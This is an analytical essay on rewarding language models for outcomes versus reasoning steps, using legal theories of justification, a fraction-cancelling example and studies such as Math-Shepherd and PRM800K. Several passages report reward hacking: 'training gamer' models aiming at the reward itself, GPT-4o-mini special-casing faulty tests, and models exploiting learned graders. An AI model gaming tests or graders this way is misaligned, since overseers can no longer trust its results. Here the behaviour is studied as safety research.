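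Aims are especially hard to shape with rewards, because models with different aims can receive the same reward. *Scheming AIs* (2023) contrasts two models that will both tend to score well in training. The "training saint" wants what developers set out to reward, such as collecting gold coins in a game, while the "training gamer" aims at the reward process itself.

### Ferzan's three standpoints

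As a defender of process rewards could point out, graders judge more than the wording, since they ask whether each step was sensible. But whether a step was sensible depends on the evidence for it, and a person can do what the evidence supports for a bad reason.

The American law professor Kimberly Ferzan draws the necessary distinctions in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, a critique of Robinson. Following the philosophers Derek Parfit and Victor Tadros, she distinguishes three standpoints for judging an act. A *fact-relative* judgement uses all the facts, an *evidence-relative* judgement uses the information available to the actor, and a *belief-relative* judgement uses what the actor believed. She imagines Alice speeding through an intersection at 100 miles an hour. Given all the facts, it may be certain that Alice will miss everyone. Given the evidence, she is taking a serious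 risk, because a school bus is approaching. Given her beliefs, the risk is lower, because she is distracted and has not seen the bus.

Ferzan uses these standpoints to argue that Robinson, the leading deeds theorist, contradicts himself. In one of her cases, Alex is driving with Betty when she turns green and begins to vomit. He thinks her life is in danger, so he speeds to the hospital and runs a red light, but she only has a bad hangover. In another, Ellen is jogging at night when a man runs up behind her and grabs her arm. She fears an attack and stabs him, but he was trying to return the keys she had dropped.

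Alex and Ellen both make a reasonable mistake, and neither in fact does any good. Robinson nevertheless treats them differently. He defines a prohibited risk by what a reasonable person would judge, so Alex breaks no rule of conduct. Ellen does break one and has only an excuse. Ferzan concludes that Robinson must choose, because if a rule of conduct can permit a reasonable mistake, it should permit Ellen's as well as Alex's.

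A deeds theorist could restore consistency by treating Alex as merely excused too. This is hard to accept, because a careful driver who unforeseeably hits someone would then also have broken a rule of conduct. Judging risk seems to require the evidence-relative standpoint, because someone who knew every fact would already know which harms will happen.

None of the three standpoints concerns motive. Suppose Alex sees Betty turn green and has good grounds for thinking that she may die, but runs the light because he is worried about his upholstery. The evidence supports running the light just as strongly as before, and only his reason has changed. In a note on Robinson's debate with Fletcher, Ferzan distinguishes the requirement of a reasonable belief from the requirement to act for the right reason.

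A grader who approves a step as sensible given the available information judges it the way Ferzan's evidence-relative observer judges Alex's driving. The bus answer passes because the timetable supported it. It would also pass if the model had guessed 10:15 and then written a calculation that happened to fit.

AI researchers have described the two training signals in similar terms. *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought's early case for supervising process, describes a model that advises on business decisions. Its developers could train it on business returns, which favours actions that look good "in hindsight", or train it to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor "in foresight".

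MONA, a method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea of foresight more strictly. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn a long plan that its overseers do not understand. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give this score without using the action's actual results.

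One drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it would have difficulty learning moves like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move proved brilliant, so it was right on the facts, but it looked like a blunder on the evidence available to human observers at the time. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think well of its action. The approval score measures how good an action seems in advance, so an agent with a bad aim can also score well.

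### Judging one act and changing later ones

A court judges one past act. When a deeds theorist asks whether Jill's shot was justified, it doesn't matter that a habit of shooting people with unattractive noses would usually end badly. Training instead uses a score to change the model, which then faces new problems.

A person can therefore accept the deeds theory about Jill and still want to discourage digit-striking. In 360 proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators and no zeros, the second digit of the numerator is the first digit of the denominator, as in 16/64. Striking out the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them. Even a developer who cares only about right answers has good reason to discourage a method that fails on the other 356.

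Gardner's claim that people who act for good reasons do right more reliably proves little about Jill, but it fits training much better. Reliability is a large part of what a developer wants, and the developer doesn't need a verdict on a single act.

Repetition also narrows the gap between facts and evidence. On any single attempt, an outcome reward is fact-relative, and the bus answer earns 0 because of roadworks the model had no way of knowing about. Suppose, though, that the bus keeps to its timetable on 95 days in 100. Trusting the timetable earns an average of 0.95, and any other answer earns at most 0.05. Over many attempts, training on outcomes therefore favours the answer $y$ that has the highest value of

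$$\Pr(y \text{ passes the check} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt. The prompt contains the model's evidence about the particular case, so scoring many answers by the facts pushes the model towards what the evidence supports.

One objection to the deeds theory is that it gives people no guidance. Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, also raises this objection against purely fact-relative theories of just war. The objection is weaker in the case of training, because a model does not use the outcome reward to choose its answer. The reward arrives afterwards and changes the model. The objection is stronger again when results are rare or slow to arrive. Ought gives the example of predictions about the long-term consequences of vaccines, for which a developer may have little to judge except the reasoning.

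*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* shows that right answers during training do not guarantee good conduct afterwards. The experimenters gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one faulty test each, and a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests even by writing a special case for the faulty one. They kept only the honest solutions, removed the encouragement from the prompt, and trained the model on them. The trained model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. About a third of the reasoning traces it was trained on stated an intention to pass the tests, and the experimenters think that training on this reasoning caused the increase. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, comments that the result depends on why the model made a choice as well as on what it chose.

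The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the original prompt left in place. The experimenters used only 146 training examples and one kind of coding problem, so the result shows that the effect is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. The result suggests that a developer who cares only about future answers should still look at the trace. But because the "reasons" in the experiment are written ones, it does not establish what caused any particular answer.

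Reasoning may get worse without a clear drop in outcome scores. In experiments on reward models, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares training on outcomes alone with training that also rewards sound rationales. The outcome rewards were nearly identical, but training on outcomes alone ended with a score for the stated rationales about 24% lower.

Law, like training, is partly meant to shape future conduct. Legislators want punishment to deter, and Robinson's rules of conduct set out what people may do in future. But punishment deters by giving people a consequence to take into account, while a training update alters the model directly. A court also owes Jill a verdict on what she did, but nobody owes a digit-striking solution its full mark, so a developer may withhold the mark simply because doing so will make the next version of the model better.

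### Whether a model has reasons at all

A lawyer could object that a model has no reasons in the legal sense, because a motivating reason is something a person treats as counting in favour of an act. On this view, a language model's inputs merely cause its outputs, as a cold room causes a thermostat to turn on the heater, though the model is far more complicated.

The objection does little to weaken process rewards as a way of judging written steps. Whether a step follows from the previous one depends on the text, and a teacher can mark an anonymous proof without a theory of who or what wrote it. Researchers can also still ask what caused an answer, since even a thermostat's behavior has causes. But the objection makes it doubtful that those causes deserve to be called reasons, and it is most serious for claims about a model's aims.

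Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, acknowledge that attributing intentions to AI systems is contentious, and propose a definition that researchers can apply to behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends its action to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition matches what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the person wants the outcome.

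Developers could apply the same idea to a model that writes a special case for a faulty test. They could change the task so that code that properly solves it also passes. If the model then stops writing the special case, that is evidence that it had been aiming to pass the test.

The method has limits. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences if the agent is robustly optimal, which means roughly that it still chooses the best action when circumstances change. A model that strikes the sixes from 36/64, and so gets the wrong answer, is not close to robustly optimal.

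Jill deserves punishment because she was ready to kill a man over his nose, but even a successful test would only show a pattern in a model's choices, which does not by itself make the model deserve anything. The reasons theory's account of blame therefore has no clear equivalent in training. Gardner's point about reliability still applies, because striking the 6s from 36/64 gives the wrong answer whether or not anyone is to blame.

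## How outcome rewards reinforce correct answers reached by invalid means

An attempt that divides 16/64 properly and one that strikes out the sixes get the same advantage, which is +1 each if they are the only two right answers in a group of four. The advantage is larger when fewer attempts are right, so an invalid method is reinforced most on problems that the model otherwise fails. If the attempt that strikes out the sixes is the only right one of the four, its advantage is about +1.73. If three are right, each gets about +0.58. If all four are right, the rewards don't vary, so every advantage is 0 and training changes nothing.

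Some developers, including Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *AudioRSI*, which trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings, don't divide by the standard deviation. The two right answers in the first group would then still get the same value, +0.5 instead of +1.

### A model with ten fractions

Whether these pushes add up to a habit depends on the whole training set. Suppose a model trains on ten fractions: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65, 49/98, 166/664, 199/995, 266/665, 499/998, 13/39 and 24/48. Striking out the shared digits gives the correct answer for the first eight. In 166/664, for example, striking both sixes from top and bottom leaves 1/4, which is correct. The trick fails on the last two, turning 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3, and 24/48 into 2/8 instead of 1/2. Its success rate, $q$, is therefore 0.8. Suppose the model can also reduce fractions properly but sometimes makes mistakes,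 so the proper method's success rate, $p$, is 0.7.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model uses the trick on any given fraction. A single adjustable number $\theta$, called a logit, sets this probability through $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so raising $\theta$ raises $\pi$. The expected reward is

$$J = \pi q + (1-\pi)p$$

and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \pi(1-\pi)(q-p)$$

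Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that increases the reward. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is positive as long as the model sometimes uses each method, so the direction depends only on whether $q$ is larger than $p$. Here $q-p$ is +0.1, so training makes the model use the trick more often.

If the model starts by using each method half the time, its accuracy is 75%, and 35% of its attempts are valid from start to finish. As $\pi$ approaches 1, accuracy rises to 80% and the share of valid attempts falls to zero. A developer who watched only accuracy would think training was going well.

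The result reverses when the training set also includes fractions whose numerator and denominator share a digit but for which the trick fails, such as 36/64 and 12/24. The table shows this case, with $p$ still at 0.7.

| Training set | Trick's success rate $q$ | Slope at $\pi = 0.5$ | Effect on the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten fractions | 0.80 | +0.025 | Grows |
| With 36/64 added | 0.73 | +0.007 | Grows slowly |
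| With 36/64 and 12/24 added | 0.67 | −0.008 | Shrinks slowly |
| With ten such fractions added | 0.40 | −0.075 | Shrinks |

Two extra fractions are enough to change which method training favors. In general, an invalid method fades if it fails often enough in training to do worse than the valid methods the model would otherwise use. If it does as well or better, it persists or spreads.

Whether guessing earns more reward than a valid method depends partly on the question format. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so guessing earns more on average than any valid method that is right less often. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, acknowledges that the model could learn to pick the right letter without mastering the clinical logic. A blind guess almost never works when the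 answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

The ten-fraction model leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, it uses the same $\pi$ for every fraction, but a language model can respond differently to different prompts. If training could set a separate probability for each fraction, the language model would learn to use the trick on the eight fractions where it always works and proper reduction on the other two, and its accuracy would be 94%. Adding 36/64 to the training set would then not stop it from using the trick on 16/64. A broad training set protects against an invalid method only to the extent that the language model treats the problems alike.

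Second, $p$ may rise above 0.7, because training also rewards reductions without slips more than reductions with them. Once $p$ passes 0.8, the model starts to use the trick less often, even on the original ten fractions. But the model can improve at proper reduction only while it attempts it, and when $\pi$ reaches 0.99, about 96% of groups of four contain no proper reduction. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a similar danger in an idealised model with two competing kinds of solution, where training can settle on the wrong kind before a rare correct solution appears in the samples.

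### A theorem that outcome rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct argument that ordinary training meets the condition, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a correct trace leads to a right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for an incorrect trace. Their main assumption is that $\alpha > \beta$, because training on a vast amount of text gives a model a strong tendency to reason logically. They also assume that groups are large enough to give stable averages and that rewards vary somewhat.

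If a share $c$ of the traces is correct, the average reward is $c\alpha + (1-c)\beta$. Subtracting this average from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the expected advantage of each kind of trace:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{-c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

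Whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes correct traces steadily more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

The assumption resembles the condition that $p$ exceeds $q$, but it is easier to satisfy because $\beta$ averages over every kind of incorrect trace. In the ten-fraction model with $\pi$ at 0.5, the 35% of attempts that are valid throughout always give the right answer, so $\alpha$ is 1. The other 65% use either the trick, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, or reductions with slips, which never do. Together they succeed about 62% of the time, so $\beta$ is about 0.62, well below $\alpha$. But the trick's success rate is still above the overall average of 75%, so training makes the trick more common.

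In this example, both of the theorem's inequalities hold while the share of correct traces falls towards zero. Because $\theta$ controls the choice of method but not the rate of slips, discouraging slips also discourages proper reduction itself. To conclude from the inequalities that the share of correct traces will grow, one must also assume that training can make error-free solutions more likely without doing the same for similar flawed ones. Large models probably satisfy this assumption better than a model with one parameter does, but the theorem does not prove that it holds.

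Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail. A bias from the model's earlier training may happen to produce right answers, and outcome rewards may then reinforce that bias. They suggest that developers may need other techniques, such as learning from human feedback, to correct it.

One of the paper's examples is a more advanced version of the 16/64 case. An AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly concludes that the rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular and bisect each other. A square's diagonals must also be equal in length. The model then places the crossing point of the diagonals on the hyperbola itself, which contradicts the problem, but still arrives at the correct answer of 480.

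### Counting only the answers with correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues wanted to explain a puzzling result about outcome rewards. Researchers often measure a model by *Pass@K*, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem gives the right answer. Training on outcomes usually raises Pass@1. But Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that when $K$ is large, the base model (the model before this training) often overtakes the trained one. They inferred that the training only makes a model quicker to find solutions the base model could already produce.

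Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K gives a base model credit for lucky answers. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, where CoT stands for chain of thought, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $C$ have the right answer and $D$ have both the right answer and a correct trace, the two measures are

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-C}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-D}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

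Each fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include no success. If four of ten attempts give the right answer but only one of those has a correct trace, Pass@2 is 67% and CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcomes using DAPO, a published training recipe. There were too many traces to check by hand, so a smaller DeepSeek model judged each one three times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases themselves. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better test because it was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

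The benefit was less apparent on two easier sets of mathematics problems, because the base model already solved most of them within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues note that their theorem covers the training problems and does not guarantee that better reasoning will carry over to others.

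They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of right answers whose traces were correct. This share rose from the first steps, which fits the theorem. But on the easier training questions, accuracy was close to 100% after 180 steps, while a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. This may be because the advantage formula gives 0 for every attempt once all attempts at a question reach the right answer, so the reward no longer discourages the flawed ones.

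### Evidence that flawed reasoning persists

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) finds that outcome training reduces errors in the individual steps of reasoning traces, especially on problems that only the trained model solves. It also warns that a trace can be consistent from step to step without being a valid solution.

Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning is common before training with outcome rewards starts. The model they used as a judge classified between 20% and 40% of the correct answers from various language models as resting on unreliable reasoning. Such answers persisted throughout training.

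Flawed reasoning lasts longest on certain problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) collected right answers to samples of 100 problems of different kinds and used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind them. The reasoning was better on problems that were easy for the model from the start. On problems the study calls unlearnable, the reasoning behind right answers was poor and did not improve effectively during training. The study suggests that the model may be relying on shortcuts that do not generalise. This would be expected if a model can treat some problems separately from the rest, as in the case with a separate probability for each fraction.

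Researchers also still disagree about how to interpret Pass@K. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* treats the fall in Pass@K at large $K$ as a real loss, in which training makes rare correct solutions to borderline problems too unlikely to find. The two explanations are compatible, because some of the base model's extra successes may be lucky, as with the rhombus, while others may be sound solutions that training has made rarer. We can only learn how many are of each kind by checking the traces.

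Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, raise a different difficulty for the theorem. They cut off a model's reasoning trace at successive points and measured how likely the model was to give its final answer from each one. If the answer is just as likely before the trace as after it, the trace did not contribute to the answer. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, the trace's causal importance fell on 19. It rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

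On many of the puzzles where the trace ended up with little influence, a model trained to answer without any trace did about as well. In a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan. Outcome training can therefore improve a model's answers without improving its written reasoning, because the reasoning may have little to do with the answers. This result shows that the link between correct traces and right answers, which the theorem relies on, may be weak on tasks where the model doesn't need a trace. It doesn't overturn the result from Wen and colleagues, because the models were much smaller than the one they studied and the tasks were mostly not competition mathematics.

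*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that outcome training on arithmetic changes which outputs the model produces but does not reshape its internal representations of reasoning errors.

Together, these studies support a weaker claim than the theorem's. Outcome rewards often improve reasoning on average, particularly on hard problems whose answers are difficult to guess, but they leave in place invalid methods that already give right answers.

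### Wrong answers that pass a faulty check

A wrong answer can also earn a full reward if the check is faulty. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, for example, code returned 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to pass such a test. By contrast, 1/4 is the right value of 16/64 however the model found it.

The solver who strikes out digits resembles Dadson, who did not know the fact that could have justified his shot. Deeds theorists and reasons theorists disagree about such cases of unknowing justification. The faulty code instead resembles a man who shoots and kills a harmless rival and goes free because a witness falsely testifies that the rival had drawn a gun. Both groups agree that this killing was unjustified and that the court made a mistake.

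AI researchers often use the term "false positive" both when a checker accepts a wrong answer and when it accepts a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. The first is an error whether the developer meant to reward correct answers or valid reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that the second is an error only if the developer meant to reward valid reasoning.

The mathematics of the two cases is nevertheless similar. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an unreliable checker and finds that the outcome depends on

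$$J_{\text{Y}} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (The quantity is known as Youden's index.) When it is positive, wrong answers die out, and when it is negative, they take over. This is the condition from the ten fractions again, with wrong answers in place of the trick, FPR in place of $q$ and TPR in place of $p$. A checker that accepts 95% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones has an index of 0.65, so on this model even quite a careless checker teaches the right lesson in the end.

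*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction with test suites that naturally let some wrong programs through. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common in any of the three model families. Their share drifted down in one, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long.

A single index for the whole checker can hide a particular weakness, just as $\beta$ can hide a successful trick. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) points out that unit tests rarely cover everything a program might do, so they may accept the same kind of wrong program every time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that the pattern of such errors matters more than their overall rate, and that systematic errors can stall training or make it collapse.

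A developer can stop faulty code from passing by correcting the tests or adding more, but improving the answer checker won't help with 16/64, because 1/4 is the right answer. The developer has to add problems on which the trick fails or check the steps.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

The best-known defence of outcome rewards is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the reasoning model that made them popular. It describes a first version, R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Programs checked both, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches without having been shown examples of either.

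DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning trace because its researchers wanted to let the model explore freely and suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what it could discover. A grader who expects familiar steps may mark down a valid method that no person would have tried, but a program that compares final answers will accept it.

The report also gives three reasons why DeepSeek did not use a process reward model to train R1-Zero. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to produce in large numbers. Third, a model in training will learn to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek makes the third objection to learned graders of final answers too,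 so it preferred fixed rules to any learned grader for mathematics, code and logic.

DeepSeek presents these practical objections as its own experience, not as proof that scoring steps cannot work. It says process reward models are good at choosing the best of several finished answers and at guiding a search, but in its large-scale training experiments the benefits did not justify the extra computation.

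DeepSeek shaped the reasoning trace more directly when it trained the final R1 model. R1-Zero's reasoning had been hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also used learned reward models for general requests, and the one for safety judged the trace as well as the reply. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led the model to exploit them.

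The rise in AIME scores is strong evidence that outcome rewards can produce a capable model. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's methods are valid, since a correct answer earns the same credit however it was reached. AIME answers are hard to guess, but Qwen2.5-32B still reached the correct answer of 480 on one problem through a false claim about rhombuses. To catch that mistake, a grader would have to notice that a rhombus need not be a square, and DeepSeek doubted that anyone could make such judgements reliably and efficiently enough for training.

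## How reasoning steps are scored and what the scores measure

A process reward model learns from scored reasoning steps, so it tends to reproduce errors in the scores. Developers have taken these scores from people, from other models, and from the answers that tend to follow a step.

### Labels from people

The best-known attempt to use human graders is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of challenging mathematics problems, with one step on each line. Labellers then marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative step. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution,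 because the researchers didn't want to tie them to one method.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Before joining the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Lightman and colleagues then trained a scorer to predict the label of each step.

Because labelling was expensive, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so each contained a mistake the scorer had missed. This made good use of the labellers' time, but only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer. The scorer therefore had relatively few chances to learn about mistakes that leave the answer right, like the one in 16/64.

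Later developers moved towards automatic labels because of the cost. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that human graders have a more basic limitation, because checking steps gets much harder as problems approach Olympiad level. Labellers may then reject valid reasoning because they can't follow it.

### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a calculation. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, they give a second model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to that step, and let it finish the solution several times. If $N$ continuations end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the right answer is $a^*$, the soft score of step $k$ is

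$$s_k = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

The hard score is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does.

Suppose a completer writes eight continuations from each step in the table. The counts are invented, but each is the kind of result one would expect.

| Fraction and step | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
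| 16/64, strike out the sixes | No | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 16/64, divide both by 16 | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 36/64, strike out the sixes | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 221/323, divide both by 17 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 leaves almost nothing to get wrong, so this invalid step gets a higher soft score than the valid one. In 36/64, one continuation corrects the mistake by starting again, which is enough for a hard score of 1. In the last row, dividing by 17 is correct and leads to 13/19, but this completer often gets long division wrong, which lowers the step's score.

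A continuation score is therefore computed entirely from outcomes, although it looks like a judgement of reasoning. It estimates the probability that this completer will reach the right answer from this point. Neither formula includes a check on whether the step follows from the previous one. Scoring steps this way is something like applying the deeds theory to each step in turn.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels contain noise. They labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, and the hard scores matched 86% of these labels with four continuations per step. Agreement fell with more continuations. They suspect false positives, which do become more likely as the number of continuations $N$ grows. If a completer reaches the correct answer from an invalid step one time in ten, the chance that the step gets a hard score of 1 is $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 34% with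 four continuations, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. The soft score doesn't have this problem, and it came closer to the human labels as $N$ grew.

The labels also depend on which model completes the solution. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that had not been trained on the questions in the hand-labelled sample gave noticeably worse ones. A step's label can therefore change from bad to good because the completer was trained on that problem.

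Developers have since refined the method. *SCAN* (2025) tries to remove noise from the labels and reduce the computation they require. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains models to write tests that reveal faults in code, and scores each step by comparing the success rates before and after it. Human reviewers checked 450 of its labels and corrected 46. Comparing with the previous step makes the score fairer on hard problems, where every success rate is low. It would still reward striking out the sixes in 16/64, because that mistake makes the right answer more likely.

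### How well continuation scores find mistakes

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team tested what a scorer learns from such labels. They had first built a process reward model from continuation labels and were disappointed with it. They then compared scorers trained on labels from different sources.

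One of their tests was ProcessBench, in which a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, ProcessBench extends earlier tests of this kind to competition and Olympiad problems. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the scorer's success rates on flawed and sound solutions, so a scorer that approves everything gets 0. In the other test, the scorer picked one of eight solutions to a problem, and the researchers checked only the final answer.

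| Source of the labels | Training examples | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers when picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the fewest training examples. On the hardest problems, the scorer trained on the new continuation labels found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and flagged errors in almost half of the sound ones. It did best on grade-school problems, where a completer rarely fails after a valid step.

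The last column nearly reverses the order. The differences are small, and none of the four scorers beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. But a developer who looked only at final answers would have chosen the new continuation labels over the human ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to correct answers with flawed steps, which they often found when they checked solutions by hand, especially on hard problems. Judging scorers by final answers penalizes them for rejecting such solutions and rewards them for missing the flaws.

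ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of them, while the same base model trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%. On the 259 hardest cases, the figures were 1.2% and 28.2%. The Math-Shepherd scorer, whose training labels came from continuations, therefore missed nearly all of these errors, which an outcome reward also misses.

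Some published process reward models had drifted towards judging answers. In four of the models the team examined, the final step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of the solutions the models picked.

### Labels from another model

A model judge scores steps by reading them, rather than by counting how many continuations reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They gave it a problem and a solution divided into paragraphs, and instructed it to check each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and to stop at the first error. The prompt did not include the right answer, so the judge could not excuse a bad step by directly comparing the solution's result with that answer.

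They then combined the two kinds of automatic label by keeping a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. On 16/64, however, the judge should mark the strike as an error and the continuations would not, so the filter would remove the solution without teaching the scorer that the step is wrong. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter scorer that Zhang and colleagues eventually released, trained on filtered data, caught 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers. Its overall F1 was 73.5, compared with 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that they only prompted to act as a judge.

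Developers now commonly use such judges, but agreement between judges can vary a lot with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a step scorer for systems that search for documents before answering, using labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The research team agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 attempts. In what appears to be a separate comparison with a frontier model, kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would produce) was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and only 0.12 on reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to the subjectivity of judging whether a passage of thinking adds anything new and useful, and notes that these steps made up only a tenth of the comparison.

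Another recent approach uses a program to judge each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a line in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and labels the step by whether Lean accepts the line. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for programmatic checks more generally, because a learned step scorer is opaque and open to gaming, problems that developers had avoided by checking answers with programs. It also notes that when a model acts in the world, for example by using tools, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. Developers then estimate the action's value from eventual outcomes instead.

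### Combining the scores of several steps

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. The table compares four ways to do this when each score is the estimated probability that the step is correct.

| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Three steps at 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
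| Three steps at 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 19.00 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The second row shows a solution with one bad step. The product and the minimum both give it a low score, but the sum falls by less than a third, and the last step's score does not reflect the error. The product also falls with every additional step, so it ranks a solution with twenty good steps below one with three doubtful steps. The minimum avoids this problem, but a single unfairly low score can give a sound solution a low score overall.

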